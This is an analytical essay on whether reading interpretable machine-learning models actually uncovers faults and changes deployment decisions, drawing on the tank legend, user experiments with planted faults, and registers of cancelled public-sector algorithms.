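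A reader could not have learned anything about snow from the classifier's weights. Although it was a logistic regression, which is normally a transparent model, its inputs were numbers from inside one of Google's neural networks. The students looked at the output of an explanation tool, LIME, and nobody was deciding whether to use the classifier. So the experiment is evidence about LIME, not a case where reading a model stopped a deployment.

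In a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, the classifier becomes a neural network that learned the wrong thing by accident, and the dogs are standing on grass. Ribeiro and colleagues may have encouraged the change to a neural network, since they call the classifier that when they discuss the results.

Their paper also describes a real accident, which would make a better cautionary tale. They trained a classifier on a standard collection of online posts to tell discussions of atheism from discussions of Christianity. It scored 94.0% on the usual test but 57.3% on a new set of web pages, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier had relied on clues in the original posts, such as headers and authors' names, that were useless elsewhere. Many researchers had published classifiers trained on the same collection without noticing the problem.

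### Looking for the tanks

The story of the neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks has no traceable original. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than 20 versions, which differ on almost everything. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In Marvin Minsky's version, the researchers discover the mistake within hours. In a 2007 statistics textbook, it comes out after a failed demonstration to the military, and in a 2002 university lecture, the computer-controlled tanks start shooting at everything or nothing.

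The earliest printed version that Branwen found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, who introduce the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". (Connectionism is the neural-network approach.) Hubert Dreyfus retold it in nearly the same words in a book that year, but left out "the legend of". Later writers who give a source usually cite something recent like Dreyfus, which doesn't lead to an earlier one. Jeff Kaufman searched separately in *Detecting Tanks* and found a promising set of images, but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

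A few people remember hearing the story before then. One of them places it in 1984, with pigeons instead of a neural network.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his recollection nor their 1964 paper mentions a failure. They also removed overall brightness from the photographs, so the network would have had trouble learning to recognize the weather.

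The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a possible origin for the tank story in a 2013 email. He remembered a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he didn't claim in the email that anyone had checked.

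Branwen suggests that people repeated Fredkin's question until they treated it as fact, and that the researchers couldn't easily correct it because their later work was secret. This is plausible, but it depends on a 50-year-old memory and on a guess about whose talk Fredkin attended.

### One case, counted several times

All ten Amazon retellings appear to go back to Dastin's article, so they add no evidence that he was right, even though a story seems well confirmed when it appears in a government report, several papers and a dozen news articles.

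Suppose that you start out undecided about a story, and that a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. One report raises your confidence to 80%. Three independent reports would raise it to

$$\frac{4^3}{4^3+1} \approx 98.5\%,$$

but if two of the three are copies of the first, you should stay at 80%.

Retellings can also make one case look like several. The White House example doesn't name the company. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) repeats it with the "women's chess club captain" detail, so anyone who remembers Dastin's article can tell that it is Amazon's tool. Other readers could reasonably count it as a second employer's tool. The chess detail isn't a dependable clue, since Goodman uses rugby instead.

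The story of the London admissions program has changed in the same way. A 2017 blog post in Branwen's collection tells the tank story and then adds that the medical school at St Thomas' Hospital found its network had learned that successful students were usually white. This is almost certainly the St George's case, with the hospital changed and Franglen's program replaced by a neural network.

### Does a teaching example have to be true?

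Neil Fraser, who published a popular version of the tank story, conceded that it might be apocryphal but added that "it doesn't really matter", because it perfectly illustrates the problem with neural networks (Fraser, 1998). Mateos (2017), writing on a mailing list after reading Branwen's essay, accepted that the event never happened but still thought the story relevant, since a network does pick up on something in its data, which may not be what we wanted.

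This is a good defence of using the story to explain how a fault can arise. A student can learn about confounding by treatment from an example with made-up patients, and could learn the same lesson from the asthma rule even if nobody had ever found it. The husky experiment works just as well as an illustration if the teacher mentions that the researchers created the fault deliberately.

The defence fails when someone uses the story as evidence of what happens in practice. An invented case can't show how often models learn the wrong thing, or whether organisations then drop those models. The White House presented the hiring tool it described as a real example, and The AI Downside offers Amazon's as one of "the cases that prove it". For claims like these, it matters whether the tool rejected anyone and why the project ended.

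Branwen also points out that developers of explanation tools need real faults to test them on. Branwen doubts that faults like the one in the tank story are common or serious in practice, but lists some real ones. One comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions it used showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich already knew the tank story and was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book".

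## Experiments on whether people find faults by reading models

Accounts of discovered faults leave out the ones everyone missed. Experiments can count both, because the researchers know a model's faults before anyone else looks at it.

The results depend heavily on what participants are shown. A person reading a transparent model sees the actual numbers behind its predictions, while a person reading an explanation of an opaque model sees an estimate, which can be rough. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied LIME, the tool from the husky experiment, to a transparent model whose most influential features were already known. LIME misidentified about half of the top ten, and larger samples didn't fix the problem. So someone who misses a fault in an opaque model may have correctly read an inaccurate explanation.

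### Using a readable model is different from checking it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 laypeople. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds up weighted features like a logistic regression but predicts an amount instead of a probability. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights.

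The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, almost as much as its floor area did, so the predicted price was much too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights corrected its absurd price for this apartment less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. Seeing the weights of a two-feature model helped people predict its prices, but didn't help them notice that this one was absurd.

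The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning, in red, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made much difference. The disadvantage of seeing the weights also disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

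This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a doctor using a readable model at the bedside will catch its mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence against the asthma story. Caruana's team had to decide whether a model was fit to use. Seeing the weights hindered the participants in this experiment, but their task was to price an apartment, and nobody asked them whether $350,000 per bathroom was sensible. The researchers who ran the experiment were looking for a weakness, and they say they could easily see from the same weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which is how they knew what sort of apartment to invent.

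A more recent experiment comes closer to asking people to find faults. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to predict hourly bike rentals, but gave it too little data, so some of its curves made no sense, such as one that showed demand rising in high winds. They told 42 people with business experience that the model was imperfect, showed them the curves, and let them practise with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly.

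On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They did less well when the researchers asked them which stretch of a curve was badly wrong. With six options to choose from, they were right about 33% of the time. If a share $k$ of the answers came from knowledge and the rest were random guesses, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{6} = 0.33,$$

which makes $k$ about 20%. The participants therefore beat the model while knowing where its faults were only about a fifth of the time. They may have relied on common sense about cycling, or on the feedback. Every participant saw the curves, so the experiment can't show whether the curves helped. Half of the participants could also question an AI assistant about the model, but they did no better than those with a page of written guidance.

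People seem to notice faults when a model displays its intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model detects concepts in a case, displays them in ordinary words, and bases its prediction on them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople who could change the concepts made more changes when the model was inaccurate. But *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports signs that participants rejected correct predictions more often when they saw wrongly detected concepts, unless they could correct them. No case had more than two such errors, so this evidence is tentative.

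### Data scientists looking for planted faults

Professional model builders discovered the asthma rule and Amazon's word weights. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They planted several common faults in census data on income and gave each participant a trained model to explore. Six had a GAM and its curves. The other five had an opaque model and SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction into a contribution from every feature.

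| Fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994, so the model might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

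The researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now, so participants could notice the first fault without a plot. The last four faults are a better test because they were in the data and affected the plots. Participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted and the questions pointed to the right features.

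Some participants noticed a fault but decided it made sense. The altered ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at age 38. One person reading the GAM noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The Münster doctors who reviewed their own intensive-care model also reported being tempted to invent reasons for odd curves.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half got plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, as they should have been, but just as willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two thirds in favour.

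People given GAMs read the plots more accurately and with less effort than people given SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when its feature names were in the wrong places. But the researchers don't say how many of the planted faults each group found, so the 25% can't be split between the GAM and SHAP groups. Caruana, who had good reason to hope for a better result, was one of the researchers.

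People who had used machine learning for longer, and people who read the plots more accurately, gave the model lower ratings for deployment. This suggests that an organisation's choice of reader matters at least as much as its choice of model.

### Explanations of opaque models

The students in the husky experiment saw pictures in which the snow was already highlighted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. The researchers trained image models to rely on a spurious signal, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The signals included a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

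They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
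|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A map of influential pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations moved people from approving the faulty model to being undecided about it, a useful change but not enough to stop a deployment. The only group to reject the faulty model had received a warning, so they in effect knew what to look for, and they also saw scores for named concepts, one of which could be the spurious signal itself.

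The pixel maps also raised false alarms, which could easily lead a developer who trusted them to reject the wrong model. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. For dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on a model that ignored it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal signals that nobody suspected. But its method measures whether the explanations contain the necessary information, not whether a person would notice it.

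Clinicians did not benefit from explanations even when the explanations showed the model's fault. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from deliberately biased models.

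| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Normal model | 75.9% |
| Normal model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model was using, and for the biased models these were sometimes plainly irrelevant, such as areas of low bone density. Accuracy still recovered by only about two of the 11.3 points lost, which could easily be chance. The true effect could be anywhere from a slight further loss to a recovery of 7.2 points.

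These clinicians knew the field, so expertise alone isn't enough to find a model's faults. They were also diagnosing patients rather than reviewing the model, just as the people in the apartment experiment were pricing apartments, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions. A highlighted patch of bone is harder to interpret than a weight, because it doesn't show whether the model counted it as evidence for or against pneumonia.

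Image explanations may add little even when nothing is wrong with the model. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias, so much of the more favorable evidence is weak.

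### When explanations reveal bias, and when they hide it

One experiment bears directly on Amazon's résumé tool, which the sources described as penalizing both the word "women's" and two women's colleges. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained models that were biased against women to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some participants saw applicants' gender, while others saw the university each applicant had attended, which for some women was a women's college. The explanation was a chart of how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

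The chart helped people notice unfairness when the feature was gender, but not when it was the university. In both cases it also made them more likely to go along with the model's biased predictions. People given the university version noticed the unfairness and made fairer decisions when they were told both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. If Amazon's developers found the penalty for women's colleges by reading weights, they had to recognise the names, and they may have been looking for them because they had already seen that the model penalised the word "women's".

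Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, report the most encouraging result from a large study. They asked 818 people, most of them new to machine learning, to judge a loan model that favoured men. The model was opaque but had only five features, one of which was sex. People understood the model much better when the explanation stated the size and direction of each feature's effect than when they had to work these out from a graph. They also rightly saw more bias and trusted the model less.

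In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added the missing values to one of the less explicit displays. This increased the bias that people perceived by 0.22 standard deviations, a real but small effect. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a random person who saw the clearer display would perceive more bias than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

More information about a model can also lead people to support it without good reason. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions. Some also saw statistics about its accuracy, and others saw those statistics along with charts of each candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates.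 All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule.

People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, although it fits in one short sentence and anyone who read it would have known exactly what was wrong. This result favors transparent models over dashboards.

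Earlier research is also mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including wrong ones. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a 2015 study as evidence that people who understand a model are better at debugging it.

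The simplest remedy is to tell people about the problem, though someone has to find it first. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 laypeople make parole decisions, some of them with a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, people decided more fairly than they did unaided, but only marginally more fairly than with the AI's recommendations alone. A random number generator had produced the bias figures, so the participants had no real fault to detect.

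### What makes a fault easy to see

Faults are easiest to find when they come from one named feature whose effect goes in a surprising direction. The asthma rule and a penalty for the word "women's" are both faults of this kind. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, replacing gender with university hid the same bias. The reader also has to know the field well enough to be surprised, as the pneumonia doctors did.

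People easily miss a fault in a model when the direction of an effect seems plausible, because they are good at thinking of reasons for it. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to have inherited assets. An equally convenient explanation about muscle mass helped keep race terms in kidney equations for 22 years.

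Correlated features also hide faults, because the model splits the effect between them. Only three of the 11 data scientists in Kaur's study noticed that education appeared twice, although the researchers had asked about both versions.

Models with more terms are harder to use and take longer to read. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates of anyone with a model. The Münster team took four hours to go through 85 terms, or just under three minutes each. At that speed, the 738 pneumonia rules would take about 35 hours, and the hospital readmission model, with more than 4,000 terms, would take nearly five working weeks. Few teams would read that many terms with the same care throughout.

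### Why a real team might do better

The people in these experiments had little time. Kaur's survey took about 44 minutes on average and Kruschel's experiment 74, including the instructions. Most of Kaur's 11 data scientists had never worked with the census data. A team that spends months on one dataset can look up odd records, retrain the model, and ask the hospital why no patient has a normal heart rate. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a longer study might find different behaviour.

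A team also gets several chances. If each reader has a 25% chance of noticing a fault, as with the four data faults in Kaur's study, the chance that at least one of five readers notices it is

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%.$$

One person in 11 noticed the duplicated employer names. At that rate, there would be a 38% chance that at least one of five readers noticed them. Only one reader needs to find the fault, provided that the others listen. A 25% success rate is therefore less bad than it sounds, and the pneumonia story, in which one person noticed a rule and brought it to a meeting, is quite believable.

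The calculation assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Five doctors who learned the same explanation for a race term will probably all accept it. A sixth reader with the same training would help less than one with a different background.

Participants also got help that developers on real projects lack. Kruschel and colleagues told people that the model was faulty, and Kaur's questions directed participants to the features with problems. A developer reading a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and usually has a deadline. The experiments also counted a suspicion as a success. In an organisation somebody has to act on it, and none of these participants had to tell a manager that months of work should stop.

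## Surveys and registers: how often reading is the reason

Experiments can measure how often people notice a planted fault, but not how often reading a model changes a decision in a real organisation. That would require counting the models people read and the decisions that changed as a result. The closest substitutes are interviews with practitioners and lists of cancelled systems.

### Interviews with people who build models

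*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so talked about how their organisations used such tools. Most of this second group came from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in the industry.

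The main users of explanations were engineers, who checked models before deployment. They looked for places where an explanation conflicted with their own intuition or an expert's, much as the pneumonia doctors did with the asthma rule. Explanations rarely reached the people the models affected.

These interviews can't show how often the checks changed anything. Bhatt and colleagues give nine example questions from the interviews, and none is about whether an explanation ever led someone to drop or change a model. Their summary of findings doesn't count such cases either.

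Most of the tools also explained one prediction at a time. None of the interviewees had deployed an explanation of a whole model, though some had studied them in research. An engineer using these tools might have to look at many patients before noticing that asthma always lowered the predicted risk, whereas a GAM would show it on one plot. A count of the decisions these tools changed would therefore be weak evidence about transparent models.

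Anyone counting these cases would also need to define "changed". One data scientist wondered whether a model with 60 features would work just as well with five. If a team read that model and removed the other 55 features, they would have changed it because of what they read, but few people would group that change with the asthma rule.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, hospital suppliers and social media firms. The researchers began with acquaintances who had dealt with interpretability at work, then asked them to suggest others. This is a sensible way to learn what the work involves, but a poor way to find out how common it is, because the sample favors people who already do it.

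Chappidi and Singh's survey of abandoned systems comes closer to showing how often reading a model is the reason for abandoning it, but the practitioners gave overlapping reasons, so the effect of reading is hard to isolate. The best evidence on edits to models is still Wang and colleagues' interviews, though everyone they interviewed already used generalized additive models (GAMs).

### Why organisations cancelled 61 systems

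Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, list 61 automated systems that organisations, mostly public bodies, had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. The researchers work at the Data Justice Lab, which studies how governments use data. They found the systems by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, then recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision:

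| Factor | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
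| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the average system has 2.4 factors. There is no category for inspecting a model's logic. An agency could have doubted a system's effectiveness after reading the model, but where the case descriptions give evidence, it is usually about results. A Swedish review found that 10–15% of an automated benefits system's decisions were wrong. West Midlands Police tested a tool for predicting gun and knife crime that was supposed to be up to 75% accurate, and found it was 14–19% accurate in their area.

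The descriptions are detailed enough for a rough count of how often reading played a part. There are 50 of them, since one covers a dozen cities that banned facial recognition. Of these, 28 concern systems that scored, sorted or flagged people, families or places. The other 22 are about things like facial recognition, payroll software and health records, where there was no score for anyone to read. In the table below, each of the 28 appears once, in the first row that fits:

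| What the description mentions | Number | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody examined the system's criteria and found a fault | 1 | Los Angeles police (LASER and PredPol) |
| A complaint that people couldn't see how the system worked | 5 | Houston teacher scores; Los Angeles County child-risk score; Massachusetts bail tools; North Tyneside benefit checks; Polish profiles of the unemployed |
| An objection to the inputs or method, with no sign that anyone looked inside the model | 7 | A-level grades; Durham police (HART); Home Office visa ratings; West Midlands violence tool; New Zealand immigration and child-risk tools; Baden-Württemberg burglary forecasts |
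| None of these | 15 | Michigan fraud detection and food-aid matching; Illinois child-risk score; Spokane bail tool; Santa Cruz, Pittsburgh and Kent crime forecasts; Gladsaxe child-risk score; Dutch fraud detection (SyRI); Swedish benefit checks; Solothurn burglary forecasts; Hackney family-risk score; benefit checks in Bristol and in two unnamed councils; Australian debt notices (Robodebt) |

By this count, reading contributed to at most one decision in 28, or about 4%, and even that one is doubtful. In March 2019, an official audit of the Los Angeles police's data-driven programs criticised the inconsistent criteria they used to predict crime. One news site dates the suspension of LASER to August 2018, seven months before the audit, while the *Los Angeles Times* puts it after a meeting in April 2019. If the earlier date is right, the published audit can't have been the reason. The police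 chief attributed the end of PredPol, a year later, to the budget.

Another person could reasonably classify some of the other cases differently. For instance, academics reviewed the New Zealand child-risk model before a minister cancelled it, but it is unclear from the description whether they saw its weights. The A-level algorithm is also a borderline case, because critics objected that it relied on each school's past results and so held back students at improving schools. But the government backed down after students saw their grades, and in England about 40% of those were lower than their teachers' assessments.

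Complaints about systems being opaque were more common than faults found by inspecting them. Los Angeles County tested a score for the risk of harm to children and rejected it partly because the vendor wouldn't reveal how the variables affected the score. In Houston, teachers won a lawsuit over performance scores that the school district planned to use in dismissals. The vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check the evidence against them. A longer case study of SyRI would add a sixth example, since the judge criticised how hard it was to find out what the system did.

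These cases resemble the other half of the pneumonia story, in which the researchers gave up a network they couldn't read. They are evidence that opacity can count against a system, though usually alongside another problem. The Los Angeles County score, for example, also had a false positive rate of 95%.

Redden and colleagues' count has no separate category for cost, but at least four of the 28 descriptions mention the price of the software or a tight budget. Fewer mention anyone finding a fault in a model's criteria.

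### Outsiders who got hold of the formula

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place and were still using the other 16. The researchers divide critics' investigations into tests of a system's outputs and inquiries into the decisions made in designing it. They have no category for reading a model's weights either.

In at least four of the 40 cases, however, outsiders examined a formula, its variables or its method:

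- Missouri published a proposed formula for deciding who qualified for home care and invited comments. Outside researchers found logical errors and warned of severe cuts.
- In Idaho, a class action forced the state to reveal how it calculated care budgets for people with disabilities. The court found the formula arbitrary and unconstitutional.
- In Chile, an independent audit found that a child-protection score used variables that measured poverty rather than safety. The ministry rejected the findings.
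- In Argentina, a university laboratory published a technical critique of a model for predicting teenage pregnancy.

Missouri and Idaho are the best examples in either collection of people finding faults in a readable system and winning a change. If both are among the 24 abandoned systems, they make up 8% of the total, and adding Amazon's tool would raise the share to 13%. But in Missouri, home-care nurses also filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so researchers could estimate the formula's effects, and this test may have mattered more than the logical errors. The Idaho case took a lawsuit, more than $40,000 for experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

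Chile is a useful counterexample, because the auditors found a fault and the ministry kept the system anyway.

A model simple enough to read sometimes fails a test before any outsider reads it. Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a linear model for predicting sepsis but kept its workings private. Independent researchers tested it and found a lower AUC than Epic had reported and many false alarms. Epic then replaced it with a version that used different inputs and predicted a different outcome.

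Both collections include SyRI, the A-level algorithm, Houston's teacher scores, PredPol, Pittsburgh's crime forecasts and New Zealand's child-risk model, so they can't simply be added together, and similar results from the two are only partly independent.

### What gets into a register

A case needs publicity to enter either collection, so cases with a striking fault or an obvious victim are more likely to be included. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with enough public documents to reconstruct events, aimed for a variety of fields, and stopped when new cases taught them nothing more. That is a good way to learn how campaigns unfold, but a sample chosen for variety can't show how common each kind of case is. If stories about a penalty for the word "women's" spread more easily than stories about poor accuracy, the registers will overrepresent stories about such penalties.

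Other influences probably have a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Developers usually read a model before launch, when a fault is easy to fix and nobody outside knows about the project. Only three of the 61 systems in Redden and colleagues' collection ended during development and another nine after a pilot, while half had already been in use.

Even the shutdown of a live system can go unnoticed. Two British councils stopped using a tool that rated benefit claims for risk, and Redden and colleagues know this only from anonymous interviews for a different project. Durham police confirmed that they had dropped HART, a tool for assessing offenders, but wouldn't say who decided to drop it. They explained only that the model was "no longer being supported".

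A simple invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that reading ends 100 systems before launch, while failures, complaints and lawsuits end another 100 after launch. If 5 of the early endings and 60 of the late ones become public, a register will attribute

$$\frac{5}{5+60} \approx 8\%$$

of them to reading, when the true share is 50%.

The registers also depend heavily on outsiders, who usually can't read the models they criticise. If reading accounts for few cases, that may be because few people had access to the models, rather than because those with access found nothing.

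### Ten stories, two very different rates

Suppose that developers have built 20,000 models and that the public knows of ten cases in which reading one changed a decision. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Few models read | Every model read | Half of models read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Models that somebody read | 400 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that changed a decision | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
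| Share of those cases published | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Published stories | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rate among all models | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Rate among models read | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

The same ten public stories are consistent with rates among all models that differ by a factor of 50, because nobody knows how many similar cases stayed private. Finding an eleventh story would therefore do little to show how often reading a model stops or changes its deployment.

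The implications of a rate of 1 in 1,000 also depend on how many models developers read. If they read only 400 of 20,000 models and changed 20 decisions, reading is quite productive and more people should do it. If they read all 20,000 to get the same 20 changes, most teams would do better to spend the time on testing.

The real rate depends greatly on whether edits count. Most published accounts of people reading a GAM, including the Münster team's, describe at least one change to the model. If edits count, the rate among readable models that somebody reviews carefully could easily be higher than 1 in 10. If only abandonment counts, the rate is probably much lower, since none of those accounts describes a team abandoning its model because of what it read. For all models, including opaque ones and ones nobody reviews, the available evidence is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or less.

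### Records that would narrow the range

Some organisations may already have the necessary records. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that regulations require financial firms to have their risk and legal teams audit every deployed model. The audit files could show what the reviewers objected to and what happened next. To separate the effect of reading the model from the effect of testing it, the files would also need to record whether the reviewer had seen test results before looking at the model, and whether the team was already thinking of dropping it.

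A modest number of complete files would be enough to distinguish the two rates. If reading changes the decision for 1 model in 20, the chance that 100 consecutive reviews contain no such case is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 90%. The reviews would have to be consecutive, because a firm that picked its most interesting ones would recreate the original problem. One bank's files would also be weak evidence about hospitals or employers, which may have less reason to look.

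Review files cover only the models that somebody reviewed, so researchers also need an inventory. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already publish registers of the algorithms they use, and campaigners want such registers to include variables and audit results. To help measure how often reading a model stops or changes a deployment, the registers would also have to list systems that an agency changed or dropped before launch, which agencies may be reluctant to publish.

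Researchers could get a rougher answer sooner by asking interviewees about the last ten models they worked on, whether anyone read each one, and what changed afterwards. This would bring out routine cases as well as the dramatic ones people describe when asked for memorable cases. One interviewee for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, the head of machine learning at an internet company, oversaw more than 50 models, so even a few people in similar jobs could cover several hundred.
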